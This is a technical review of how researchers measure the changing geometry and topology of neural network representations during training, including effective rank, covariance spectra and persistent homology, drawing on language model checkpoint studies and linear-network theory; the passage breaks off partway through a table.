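# Tracking the Geometry and Topology of Neural Network Representations During Training

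## What a trained network's final state does not show

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and combines them into a new list, using adjustable numbers called weights. The numbers in these lists are the network's activations. During training, an algorithm changes the weights in many small steps to reduce the loss, a score for how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. In a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next.

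Most studies of what networks represent internally examine a network after training has ended. A smaller number repeat the same measurements during training to find out what the sequence adds to a single final measurement.

### From activations to a point cloud

The researcher chooses a probe set, a collection of inputs that stays the same throughout. They take a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights at one step of training), run every probe input through it and record the activations of one chosen layer. The activations for each input are its representation at that layer. If the layer has 4,096 units, the representation is a list of 4,096 numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. The points for all the probe inputs form a point cloud. The researcher computes a measure of the cloud's shape, then repeats the process with the next checkpoint. The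 resulting series of values is the measure's trajectory.

*Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* (2026) uses h_{t,ℓ}(x) for the representation of input x at checkpoint t and layer ℓ. Tracking means holding the inputs and the layer fixed while varying t. The paper cautions that the common reading of two nearby vectors as a sign of similar internal states is an interpretation that needs testing for each model and task.

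A language model has separate activations for every token (a word or piece of a word), so researchers must also choose which tokens' activations to keep. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) used 250 fixed prompts per experimental condition and kept only the final token, at five evenly spaced layers, so each condition gave five clouds of 250 points at every checkpoint. The final token is a common choice because its representation draws on the whole preceding text and directly determines the prediction of what comes next, as Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*.

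Changing the probe inputs between checkpoints would spoil the comparison, because a new sample gives a somewhat different cloud even if the weights have not changed. For this reason, Krishnagopal (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, used the same held-out examples at every checkpoint. The choice of inputs also matters, since a cloud made from news sentences may show very little of what a model is learning about arithmetic.

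### Geometry and topology

The geometry of the cloud includes the distances between points, the spread in each direction, and the number of dimensions the cloud fills. The usual starting point is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies across the probe inputs and how each pair of coordinates varies together. It gives the cloud's principal directions. The first is the line along which the points spread out most, the second is the line of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. The variance along each direction is its eigenvalue. A cigar-shaped cloud has one large eigenvalue and many small ones, while a round cloud has eigenvalues of about the same size.

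Effective rank summarizes the list of eigenvalues as one number. It is the exponential of the entropy of their shares of the variance, exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), where p_i is the i-th eigenvalue divided by the sum of all of them. Twenty equal eigenvalues give an effective rank of 20, but if one direction holds 90% of the variance and nineteen others split the rest evenly, it is about 1.9.

Li and colleagues use this version. *Representations Have Trajectories* (Gowda and Mittal, 2026) instead uses the singular values of the activation matrix. For a centred cloud, these are the square roots of the eigenvalues, up to a constant factor. Taking square roots reduces their relative differences, so the same lopsided cloud has an effective rank of about 11. Effective ranks from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same definition.

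Topology describes how a shape is connected, regardless of distances. The Betti numbers count its separate pieces (connected components), loops and enclosed cavities. *Topology of Deep Neural Networks* (Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, 2020) gives the Betti numbers of a hollow sphere as (1, 0, 1), meaning one piece, no loops and one cavity, and those of the surface of a doughnut as (1, 2, 1). Stretching the sphere into a sausage shape changes nearly every distance on it but doesn't change its Betti numbers.

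A finite set of points has no loops, so topological methods join points that lie within a chosen distance of one another and examine the resulting shape. Persistent homology does this over a range of distances and records the distance at which each component, loop or cavity appears and disappears. The results therefore still depend on the distances between points.

### Which changes should count

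A good measure should ignore uninteresting changes to a point cloud, and rotation is the clearest example. If training rotated the whole cloud about its centre, all distances between points would stay the same, and a following linear layer could undo the rotation by adjusting its weights. Rotation doesn't change covariance eigenvalues, effective rank, nearest-neighbour dimension or persistent homology computed with ordinary distances.

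Comparing two checkpoints needs more care, because Krishnagopal's distance between them changes when one point cloud is rotated relative to the other, though not when both undergo the same rotation.

Rescaling the activations changes some measures but not others. Doubling every activation multiplies each eigenvalue by four but leaves the shares p_i, and therefore the effective rank, unchanged. The spectral decay exponent, which describes how quickly the sorted eigenvalues fall off, also stays the same. But raw distances double, and so do the lifetimes of loops in persistent homology. A Betti number taken at one fixed distance can also change. For example, if twelve points form a ring, each 1 unit from its neighbours, joining all pairs closer than 1.5 units gives one component with one loop. If the ring doubles in size and the cutoff stays at 1.5, there are twelve components and no loop.

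Activations often grow or shrink during training, so this problem arises in practice. *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (2026) tracks the total lifetime of loops in raw activations. It notes that this total can increase even when the loop structure at corresponding scales stays the same, so it repeats the calculation on normalised versions of the data. The choice of normalisation can affect the result. Dividing the whole point cloud by a single number preserves its shape. Standardising each coordinate separately stretches some directions more than others, so the result depends on how the cloud was oriented.

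### Two runs that end at the same number

Suppose two runs of the same network both start with an effective rank of 60, computed from eigenvalues. In run A it falls steadily to 20, while in run B it falls to 5, rises to 80 and then falls to 20. The effective rank moves by 40 in total in run A and by 55 + 75 + 60 = 190 in run B. Run B's representations lose most of their variety, then become more varied than they were at the start. Someone who measures only the finished networks gets 20 both times and might wrongly conclude that training compressed the two representations in the same way.

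Gowda and Mittal observed episodes like run B's when they trained 4,084 small networks to reproduce a known linear map. They tracked the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A value near 1 means that a single direction dominates. In 187 runs, the stable rank of the narrowest layer fell to 1.5 or below and then recovered. In 1,746 runs, it was above 1.5 at every logged epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Of the runs that recovered, 83% reached a training loss below 0.001, compared with 35% of the runs that stayed above 1.5.

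Measuring only the final networks would have missed the dip. It might also have misled, because the recovering runs ended with a lower average stable rank than the other group (2.8 against 7.8). Anyone who took high rank as a sign of health would have wrongly judged the recovering runs less healthy.

Adding the type of trajectory to a statistical model that already included architecture, optimizer and other settings raised its AUC (the chance that it ranks a successful run above a failed one) only slightly, from 0.946 to 0.966. The trajectory types take the final epoch into account, so the model does not forecast the outcome. The networks had only 32 training examples each, and many runs started from weights deliberately set to rank one, so the frequencies are weak evidence about ordinary training.

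In a grid of 6,804 runs from the same experiments, 2,846 networks ended with their representations squeezed onto a single direction, and hardly any of these learned the task. All 2,846 were already in that state at the first logged epoch, one update after initialisation, so they had not lost a working representation later in training. The final state alone does not show when the collapse happened.

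A final snapshot also does not show whether a change in shape came before or after a change in behaviour. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) trained networks on geometric questions about cities, such as the distance between two of them, and plotted the representations along their principal directions at six checkpoints. The layout was essentially fixed after about the first 15% of training, while accuracy kept rising. Six checkpoints give only a coarse record, and an early layout need not be the cause of later accuracy, but they do rule out the possibility that the layout formed only after the network became accurate. The order of such changes is also central to grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data.

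In the language models that Li and colleagues examined, the loss fell almost steadily while effective rank fell, rose and fell again. The loss curve therefore does not show the order of expansion and compression, which is visible only in the intermediate checkpoints.

Two runs can also reach the same end by different routes. Krishnagopal measures how indirect a route is with tortuosity, the total distance a representation travels between checkpoints divided by the straight-line distance from start to finish. The same ratio for the effective ranks above would be 1 for run A and 4.75 for run B. In a sweep with 30 random seeds (a seed fixes the random choices in a run), networks with more tortuous paths drifted more over another 30 epochs of training, and their representations were more sensitive to small disturbances of the weights. This held after controlling for task complexity. The straight-line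 distance predicted neither the drift nor the sensitivity. This is probably the best direct evidence that a path contains information its endpoints lack, though nobody has yet extended the analysis to large models.

Two other studies are less directly relevant than they first appear. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of image classifiers from identical starting weights. The two networks in each pair learned two groups of digits in opposite orders, then received the same further training. In 16 of 20 pairs, the accuracies came within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but the representations differed, with a mean score of 0.139 on a scale where 0 means perfect agreement. In a separate set of five pairs, the representations still differed after 50,000 further updates.

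Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers that differed only in their seed. Their final losses were within a 5% band, but after fine-tuning (further training on a new task), their accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of inputs ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Copying the representation from a good run into a poor run improved the poor run's result, but copying the outputs did not.

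Both findings show that networks with equal performance can have different representations. But these differences exist in the finished networks, so careful measurement after training could detect at least some of them. The findings therefore support measuring representations at all more than measuring them repeatedly. The final state cannot show how the differences developed during training.

In ordinary language model training, routes may also vary less than run A and run B suggest. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Accuracy, and the linguistic information that simple classifiers could extract from the representations, changed in much the same way during training across seeds. Only two of the fifty runs ended as outliers in accuracy, and they were the only two with spikes in the loss. The study shows this consistency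 only for the quantities it tracked, and Yang and Park found that seeds of two of these models still differed in a way that mattered for fine-tuning.

### Across layers, in the weights, on the loss surface

"How representations change" can also mean how they change from one layer to the next inside a single trained network. Naitzat and colleagues studied this in more than 10,000 experiments. In one, a network learned to pick out five disks in a square. The points belonging to the disks formed five separate components in the input, and these merged layer by layer until one remained. This compares layers while the weights stay fixed, whereas tracking during training follows the same layer over time. One can do both by measuring every layer at every checkpoint, but a result about layers does not establish a result about training time. For example, a network whose last layers simplify the data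 most might have learned to do so early or late in training.

Earlier work also tracked activations during training. *Spectral Analysis of Latent Representations* (Shenk, Richter and colleagues, 2019) proposed monitoring layer saturation live, defined as the number of principal directions needed to account for 99% of the variance, divided by the width of the layer. The method accumulates the covariance during training, which takes little computation but mixes activations from successive versions of the weights. Running a fixed probe set through saved checkpoints avoids this mixing.

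Other researchers analyse the weights themselves. Gogulapati (2026), in *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision*, computed persistent homology at 22 checkpoints on point clouds in which each point was one neuron's incoming weights. This method needs no probe inputs, and Gogulapati states that activations are a different object. Weights can change without affecting the representation of any probe input, for instance when the changes act only on directions that the inputs never occupy, and networks with different weights can compute the same function.

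Another approach examines the loss surface, which is how the loss varies with the weights. The local learning coefficient is one measure of its shape and can also reveal stages of development, according to the review of earlier work in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026). The coefficient describes the loss surface near the current weights and does not directly describe how the network arranges its inputs.

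### Models that come with their checkpoints

Tracking representations during training requires saved checkpoints. Anyone can produce them for a small network, but most researchers who study language models depend on what developers release. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) published *Pythia*, a set of 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and 154 checkpoints each. They saved checkpoints at step 0, at powers of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. Van der Wal and colleagues added about 7,000 checkpoints from 45 new runs, which let researchers compare seeds, though only for models of up to 410 million parameters.

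The OLMo family from the Allen Institute for AI includes larger models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released all the intermediate checkpoints of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, including those from the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason at length. It lists Marin and Apertus as other projects that share intermediate training material. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a release with checkpoints from every major training stage of a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active per token. Many other developers publish only final weights, so outsiders have no earlier checkpoints of those models to study.

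## Covariance spectra during language model training

The covariance spectrum of a point cloud is the list of its covariance eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest. A layer with 4,096 units has 4,096 eigenvalues at every checkpoint, so researchers usually reduce each spectrum to a single number. Even among reasonable choices, the number used can determine whether a representation appears to be spreading out or closing up.

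### One spectrum, several numbers

Let λ_i be the i-th eigenvalue and p_i its share of the total variance. Effective rank, as before, is exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i). Li and colleagues call it RankMe, after *RankMe* (2022), which used it to predict, without labels, how well self-supervised image models would do on downstream tasks.

The participation ratio is (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i², which equals 1 / Σ p_i². If k directions share the variance equally and the others have none, the participation ratio and the effective rank both equal k.

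The spectral decay exponent, α, describes how quickly the sorted eigenvalues decrease, assuming they follow a power law, λ_i ∝ i^(−α). If α is 1, the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first, and if α is 2, it is a hundredth, so with a larger exponent, fewer directions hold most of the variance. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) estimates α by fitting the line log λ_i = c − α log i to the spectrum.

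For example, a cloud with eigenvalues 8, 1 and 1 has shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Their entropy is about 0.64, so the effective rank is exp(0.64), or about 1.9. The participation ratio is 10² / (64 + 1 + 1), or about 1.5. The fitted line has a slope of about −2, so α is about 2.

Singular values, here the square roots 2.83, 1 and 1, give different answers for the same cloud.

| Measure | From eigenvalues 8, 1, 1 | From singular values 2.83, 1, 1 |
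|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Participation ratio | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Spectral decay exponent | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The term "singular values" in a methods section is ambiguous unless the paper names the matrix. It could mean the singular values of the activation matrix or those of its covariance matrix, which are the same as the covariance matrix's eigenvalues.

Effective rank and participation ratio can also move in opposite directions. Suppose ten directions share the variance equally at one checkpoint, so that both measures are 10. At a later checkpoint, one direction holds half the variance and 500 others split the rest evenly. The participation ratio has fallen to 4 because the largest share dominates the sum of squared shares. The effective rank has risen to about 45 because entropy gives more weight to the many small shares. A researcher could therefore correctly report compression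 using the participation ratio or expansion using the effective rank.

The decay exponent's weakness is that it depends on which part of the spectrum is used for the fit. In the example above, the first two eigenvalues alone give an exponent of 3 and the last two give 0. Real spectra have thousands of eigenvalues and follow a power law only roughly. But the exponent doesn't change with the width of the layer, as Li and colleagues point out. Effective rank can never exceed the number of units, which makes it awkward for comparing a small model with a large one.

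### Collapse, expansion and compression

Li and colleagues used covariance eigenvalues to compute effective rank and the decay exponent for two families of language models. They used OLMo-2 checkpoints from models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, spread over about 4 trillion tokens of training, and Pythia checkpoints from models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The probe set was 15,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens from FineWeb, a collection of cleaned web text. From each sequence, they took the final token's representation at the last layer. They estimate that the measures need about 10,000 samples, and values computed from small samples can shift with the number of points.

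At the start of training, the representations quickly lost variance in all but a few dominant directions. This brief collapse coincided with the warmup, when the learning rate (the size of each weight update) climbs to its peak. Effective rank then grew two- to threefold while the decay exponent fell. Later, variance concentrated again along the leading directions. The loss fell almost steadily throughout.

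Li and colleagues call the phases "warmup", "entropy-seeking" and "compression-seeking". The last two names suggest that the network has a goal, which the measurements don't show. The terms "collapse", "expansion" and "compression" describe the same curves without implying a goal.

They also looked at text a model wrote during the collapse. After 1,000 steps, or about 5 billion tokens, OLMo-2 7B continued short literary prompts with loops, in one case repeating the word "dark" until the sample ended. By step 920,000 it wrote coherent paragraphs. One might expect looping text if the representations barely differ from one context to the next. But a model is bad at nearly everything after 1,000 steps, so the samples illustrate the collapse more than they explain it.

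Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed the number of samples, the sequence length and the source of the probe text. It also appeared in intermediate layers and in Pythia models with fewer than 1 billion parameters. There may be more than three phases, however. Late in OLMo-2 7B's training, they saw signs of further expansion and compression, and they note that more training could bring additional rounds. A falling effective rank therefore doesn't show that a model has entered its last phase.

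A bigger gap in the evidence is the lack of repeated runs. Li and colleagues used models that other people had trained, so they could not vary the random seed. Their error bars show variation across subsets of the probe data at the same checkpoints, not how much the curve would differ if the model were retrained. The Pythia models were also trained on the same data in the same order, so their agreement across sizes is weaker evidence than agreement among independent runs would be.

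Cheng and colleagues supply some of what is missing by training new models and repeating the measurements. They trained four 254-million-parameter models on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Three had first trained on symbolic data (logical derivations, bracket-matching languages, or simple algorithms such as sorting). They again used 15,000 samples and the final token, and found that effective rank rose and then fell, while the decay exponent fell and then rose. The turning point came at different times in different layers.

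They report no initial collapse, but their checkpoints were probably too infrequent to show one. They saved checkpoints every 2,000 steps, and their learning rate warmup also lasted 2,000 steps. If the collapse happens during warmup, as it did in OLMo-2 and Pythia, it was over by their first checkpoint. Their results therefore confirm the expansion and the compression but do not show whether a collapse came first. They also trained only one full-length run per condition.

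The four models compressed to different degrees, and their losses did not reflect this. The model that began with logical derivations and the one that began with bracket languages both finished with a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, computed from the loss) of 11.074. But the logic model had a much lower effective rank in the later part of training, and it scored 87.4% on a set of 17 simple language tasks, against 80.3% for the bracket model.

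### A different cloud from the same model

All of these results describe variation between texts, with one point for each sequence. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) studied variation within a text. For each of 96 long documents, they took the representations of nearly all its tokens, subtracted the document's mean and computed the participation ratio of what remained. They left out the first few tokens and any others with unusually large norms, because a few extreme points can dominate a covariance matrix.

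The two clouds can behave differently. If a model gave every token in a document nearly the same representation but placed different documents far apart in many directions, the cloud of final tokens would have a high rank even though each document's cloud was close to a single point. It is therefore of some interest that Song and colleagues also found an early fall in dimension followed by a rise, across 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. They describe this as resembling the earlier result on effective rank. Because the measure, the centring and the choice of tokens all differ, only the overall pattern can be compared, not the absolute values.

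Song and colleagues combined the participation ratio with a second quantity, the distance of each document's mean from the mean of the other documents, relative to the spread within the document. When they plotted each layer by these two quantities, the later layers of eight finished models all fell in one small region. Pythia-1.4B's later layers moved into that region abruptly between steps 256 and 512. They had also been there at step 0, before any training, but the untrained network's path from layer to layer only passed through the region. A participation ratio that matches a trained model's therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned anything.

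### What the models could do in each phase

Li and colleagues asked whether the expansion and the compression coincided with different kinds of learning. One candidate was learning n-grams, or runs of n consecutive tokens. A model that has learned them well can often predict the next token from the last few without following the wider text.

To measure this, they compared each Pythia model with an ∞-gram model. At each position, the ∞-gram model finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training corpus, then predicts the next token from how often each token followed that run. Both models assign a probability to each answer in TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. The memorisation score is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of probabilities, which is high when the models rank the answers in a similar order.

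The ∞-gram predictor mostly uses short contexts. On TriviaQA, 89% of its matches were five tokens or shorter, and only 1.3% were longer than eight. The score therefore shows how closely a language model's predictions follow short-range word statistics. "Memorisation" is a strong word for this, because a model could match the corpus counts without being able to reproduce any passage.

In all five Pythia models from 1 to 12 billion parameters, the score rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) independently support the behavioural half of this account in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They examined more than 1,400 checkpoints from three kinds of architecture and found that the models' predictions overfitted to n-gram statistics, with n growing during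 training. They did not measure representations, so the evidence linking this progression to the rise in effective rank still comes from the Pythia comparison.

Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both the expansion and the compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA, another question-answering test, stayed low for much longer, then rose sharply at about the time the memorisation score levelled off, so most of the gain came during compression.

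Li and colleagues attribute the late rise to long-range dependencies, which they think TriviaQA requires and SciQ does not. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but also with others. TriviaQA also tests recall of facts, and a model may need to be trained on a fact many times before it can produce the answer unprompted. Compression comes late in training, so any ability that develops slowly will appear to be linked to it. An experiment that varied the length of the relevant context would separate these explanations better than comparing the two benchmarks does.

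Across the checkpoints of each model, SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with effective rank (−0.62 to −0.89) and positively with the decay exponent (0.54 to 0.84). SciQ accuracy also improved while effective rank was rising, so the negative correlation must come from the later checkpoints. A single correlation over a whole run therefore mixes two phases in which the relationship has opposite signs, and it does not show that a lower rank makes a better model. Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational, though they reproduce the phases in a toy model. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), a study of 108 models, describes the effective rank of one weight matrix as predictive of performance but not deterministic.

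### The directions with little variance

Li and colleagues deleted directions from the representations and measured SciQ accuracy again to test whether only the leading directions matter and the many with very little variance are noise.

| Model | All directions | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
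| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

Keeping only the ten directions of greatest variance reduced Pythia-1B's accuracy on SciQ from 0.838 to 0.225, which is no better than guessing at random among the four options (0.25). Keeping fifty directions recovered very little. Removing the top ten made almost no difference, and Pythia-1B did slightly better without them.

The information needed for this task thus lies mostly outside the directions that dominate the covariance. This is a good argument against tracking only the first few principal components during training, and a reason for caution about the participation ratio, which those components largely determine. Effective rank is better because it gives more weight to the tail, but it still weights directions by variance, which the ablation shows is a poor guide to usefulness. A fall in effective rank during compression could in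 principle come entirely from growth in a few leading directions that aren't needed for SciQ. The experiment did not track how the useful directions changed between checkpoints, so it doesn't show whether compression affected them.

### After pretraining

After pretraining a model on raw text, developers usually train it in further stages to turn it into an assistant. Li and colleagues tracked effective rank through three such stages in Tülu 3.1, an openly documented recipe from the Allen Institute for AI that starts from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

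Effective rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example instructions paired with good responses. It also rose during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to train the model to make the preferred response more probable relative to the other. It then fell steadily during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model earns a reward when a program confirms that its answer is right, for example in mathematics.

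Li and colleagues suggest that DPO raises the dimension of representations because its loss has the same form as a contrastive loss with one negative example. Contrastive losses train a network to pull matching items together and push others apart, and earlier work on images had found that this raises the dimension of representations. Li and colleagues did not test their explanation by altering the loss.

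They linked the rise under supervised fine-tuning to a greater sensitivity to the training data. To examine this, they fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in OLMo-2 1B's pretraining on a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, using five seeds for each. The longer the model had pretrained, the lower its loss on held-out conversations from the same dataset. On a different set of conversations, the loss levelled off or rose slightly.

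They also fine-tuned the same checkpoints on that second dataset and used another language model to judge which version gave better answers. The version trained on the first dataset won 14% of comparisons when it started from an early checkpoint but only 9% when it started from a late one. The base model's effective rank rose between the two checkpoints, and Li and colleagues suggest that models with a higher rank are more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data. But rank is only one of the things that pretraining changed between the two checkpoints. The rise in rank also shows that pretraining does not always end in compression.

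For reinforcement learning, they measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. They drew N = 512 answers per problem. If c of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is 1 − C(N−c, k) / C(N, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The score is the average over problems.

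As the number of attempts k grows, the score depends less on a model's reliability and more on the variety of its answers. Suppose a model solves a problem on one attempt in fifty. It has about a 28% chance of solving it within 16 attempts and more than a 99% chance within 256. If training reduces its success rate to one in a thousand, the chance within 256 attempts drops to about 23%. A model can therefore become much more reliable on problems it could already solve and still do worse at k = 256, because it has stopped producing the rare answers that solved harder ones.

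After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored higher at pass@16 than the DPO model it started from. At pass@256, it scored lower than both the DPO model and checkpoints from earlier in the reinforcement learning stage. Li and colleagues take this to suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model search.

The rank and pass@256 fell together, but the evidence that they are connected is weak. It comes from one model and one sequence of stages, and the stages differed in both data and loss. The rank was also still measured on ordinary web text, whereas pass@256 was measured on competition problems. Measuring the spectrum on the model's own attempted solutions would make the two more comparable.

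### Where the pattern changes

Kapil and Upla (2026), in *TGO-I*, found no late compression in an image classifier. They trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet-100 for 100 epochs. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. After every epoch, they ran the same 1,000 validation images through the model. Each image gives 197 tokens, so most layers produced 197,000 points in 384 dimensions.

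Effective rank, computed from covariance eigenvalues, rose in nearly every layer, quickly at first and then more slowly. The participation ratio also rose, while the share of variance along the first direction fell. The layers that turn patches into vectors and add their positions changed little. The largest rise was in the final class token, an extra token used to produce the network's output. Kapil and Upla plot these results without stating the ranks, so the size of the rise is hard to compare across studies. They also define "stable rank" differently from Gowda and Mittal. For eigenvalues 8, 1 and 1, Kapil and Upla's formula gives 1.03 and Gowda and Mittal's gives 1.25.

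The difference from language models has several possible explanations. A classifier with 100 categories and 384 dimensions has more dimensions than categories, whereas a language model must separate tens of thousands of tokens, some of them very rare, in a few thousand dimensions or fewer. The clouds also differ, because pooling every token of every image mixes variation within images with variation between them. And 100 epochs may have been too short for compression to begin. The experiment used only one network and one dataset, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. It does show that a rise followed by a fall doesn't occur in all training. It provides little evidence about the initial collapse, because it would have missed a dip that began and ended within the first epoch.

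In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) provide a better test of where that collapse comes from. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a 28-layer language model, to forecast time series such as demand or temperature. They sorted the numbers in each series into 1,024 bins and treated the bins as tokens. One version started from the weights learned in language training and another from random weights.

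At each checkpoint they passed 10,000 time series through the network and computed effective rank from the covariance eigenvalues at every layer. They excluded the first position, where language models often produce an abnormally large activation. In the randomly initialised network, the effective rank averaged over layers fell from about 440, out of a possible 1,024, to about 10 within 500 steps. In the network already trained on language, it declined gradually from about 50 to about 27.

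Roger and colleagues compare the steep fall with the collapse at the start of language model training, and they suggest that the pretrained network skips this collapse. In the OLMo-2 and Pythia results, the collapse coincided with the learning rate warmup, so either the warmup or the random starting weights could have caused it. Here both networks trained with a warmup and only the one with random weights collapsed, which points to the starting weights. However, this evidence comes from one model with one seed, and the pretrained network starts at 50, so it has much less distance to fall.

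The average over layers also hid opposite changes in effective rank within the pretrained network. During fine-tuning, effective rank rose in the middle layers (roughly 8 to 17) and fell in the early and late layers. In the randomly initialised network, it fell in all layers together. Tracking only the last layer of the pretrained network would have shown compression and missed the expansion in the middle layers.

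The choice of probe set mattered just as much. Before fine-tuning, the same pretrained network had an average effective rank of about 50 on time series and about 165 on Wikipedia passages. By the end of fine-tuning, effective rank on the Wikipedia text had fallen to about 25, and the network had become much worse at predicting that text. On time series, effective rank had fallen to 27, and forecasts had improved. Falling effective rank therefore accompanied both learning and forgetting in the same run.

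## Why dimension grows and shrinks, and whether it governs performance

The available explanations for the rise and fall of effective rank come from networks far simpler than transformers. The simplest of these networks has one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, so it only multiplies its input by one weight matrix and then by another. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived how such a network changes during training with squared-error loss.

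### Learning one direction at a time

The training data connect inputs to outputs through a set of modes. Each mode pairs an input pattern with the output pattern that accompanies it, and its strength s measures how closely the two go together. In data about living things, a strong mode might separate plants from animals and a weaker one might separate birds from fish. The modes and their strengths are the singular vectors and singular values of the input-output correlation matrix.

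The network carries each mode through two weights, a from the input pattern to the hidden layer and b from the hidden layer to the output pattern. Saxe and colleagues assume uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and starting weights that keep the modes separate. Gradient descent then gives

τ·da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ·db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Each weight grows in proportion to the other weight and to the remaining error, s − ab. If the two weights start out equal, their product u = ab follows

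τ·du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Growth is slow while u is small, fast in the middle, and stops when u reaches s. The time taken to get from a starting value u₀ to a value u is

t = (τ/2s) · ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))].

Starting from u₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 4 reaches half its final value at about 1.0τ, and a mode of strength 1 does so at about 3.5τ. The network therefore learns the strong mode almost completely before it has learned much of the weak one.

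These equations also give the spectrum of the hidden representations. With equal weights and inputs of equal variance, the covariance eigenvalue along each mode is proportional to u, so the values of u determine the effective rank.

| Time | u for s = 4 | u for s = 1 | Effective rank (eigenvalues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.00 |
| 1τ | 1.71 | 0.007 | 1.03 |
| 2τ | 4.00 | 0.05 | 1.07 |
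| 3.5τ | 4.00 | 0.52 | 1.43 |
| 6τ | 4.00 | 0.99 | 1.65 |

The number of learned modes rises in steps, from none to one to two. Effective rank starts at 2 because it ignores scale and the two modes are equally small at the start. It falls almost to 1 when the strong mode grows, then rises when the weak one follows. So even this tiny linear network, trained with a constant learning rate, shows an early collapse followed by an expansion. This supports the view that the collapse in language models comes from random starting weights more than from learning rate warmup, though a two-mode example isn't conclusive.

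The final network has u = 4 and u = 1 whatever path training takes. If both modes start at 0.1 instead of 0.001, they reach half strength at about 0.5τ and 1.1τ, so the time between them shrinks from 2.4τ to 0.6τ.

The staging depends on having two layers of weights. In a network with one layer, all modes develop at about the same time, according to *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018). With two layers, how fast the weights in one layer grow depends on the size of the weights in the other, so strong modes develop well before weak ones.

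Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations on 32 input patterns whose output features followed a branching tree. It roughly matched both linear networks that started from small random weights and a network with a nonlinear hidden layer. They expected the match with nonlinear networks to depend on the task.

The theory doesn't predict the late compression seen in language models. No mode shrinks after the network has learned it, and each weaker mode it learns later spreads the variance more evenly. A narrow hidden layer doesn't produce compression either, because a network with room for only ten modes learns the ten strongest and never learns the rest.

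### Frequent tokens and too few dimensions

Li and colleagues made a toy model with three properties of language model training that the older theory lacks. First, it uses softmax cross-entropy loss. The softmax turns the network's scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token. Second, some tokens occur more often than others. Third, the representation has fewer dimensions than there are tokens. The features are still a linear function of the input.

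At the start of training, the model gives every token about the same probability, so each training example produces an error of about the same size. A token with 100 examples contributes 100 such errors that push in a similar direction, compared with one error for a token with a single example. The model therefore learns to separate the frequent tokens first.

The second part of the explanation is how directions grow. If σ_i is the size of the representation along its i-th principal direction, then under some assumptions about the starting weights

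dσ_i/dt = η·g_i·σ_i,

where η is the learning rate and g_i measures how much of the remaining prediction error lies along that direction. As in the linear network, growth is proportional to current size, so directions that are already large take up new information faster. Li and colleagues call this "selection bias".

In the simulation, the frequent tokens separate first, and the main directions of the features line up with those of the output weights. The representations then expand, predictions for frequent tokens become more confident, and effective rank rises. Finally, the rare tokens start to form their own clusters. No unused dimensions are left, so the model has to encode these tokens along directions it already uses. After about 200 steps, the largest direction grows faster than the second largest, and effective rank falls.

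Proportional growth alone doesn't produce this fall. If g_i were the same for every direction, each σ_i would grow by the same percentage and effective rank would stay constant. For effective rank to fall, the leftover error must lie mostly along the directions that are already largest. This happens in the simulation, but the accompanying theorems establish only the growth law and the early advantage of frequent tokens, so the explanation of the turning point rests on the simulation.

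Li and colleagues then removed the ingredients one at a time.

| Toy model | Effective rank after the initial phase |
|---|---|
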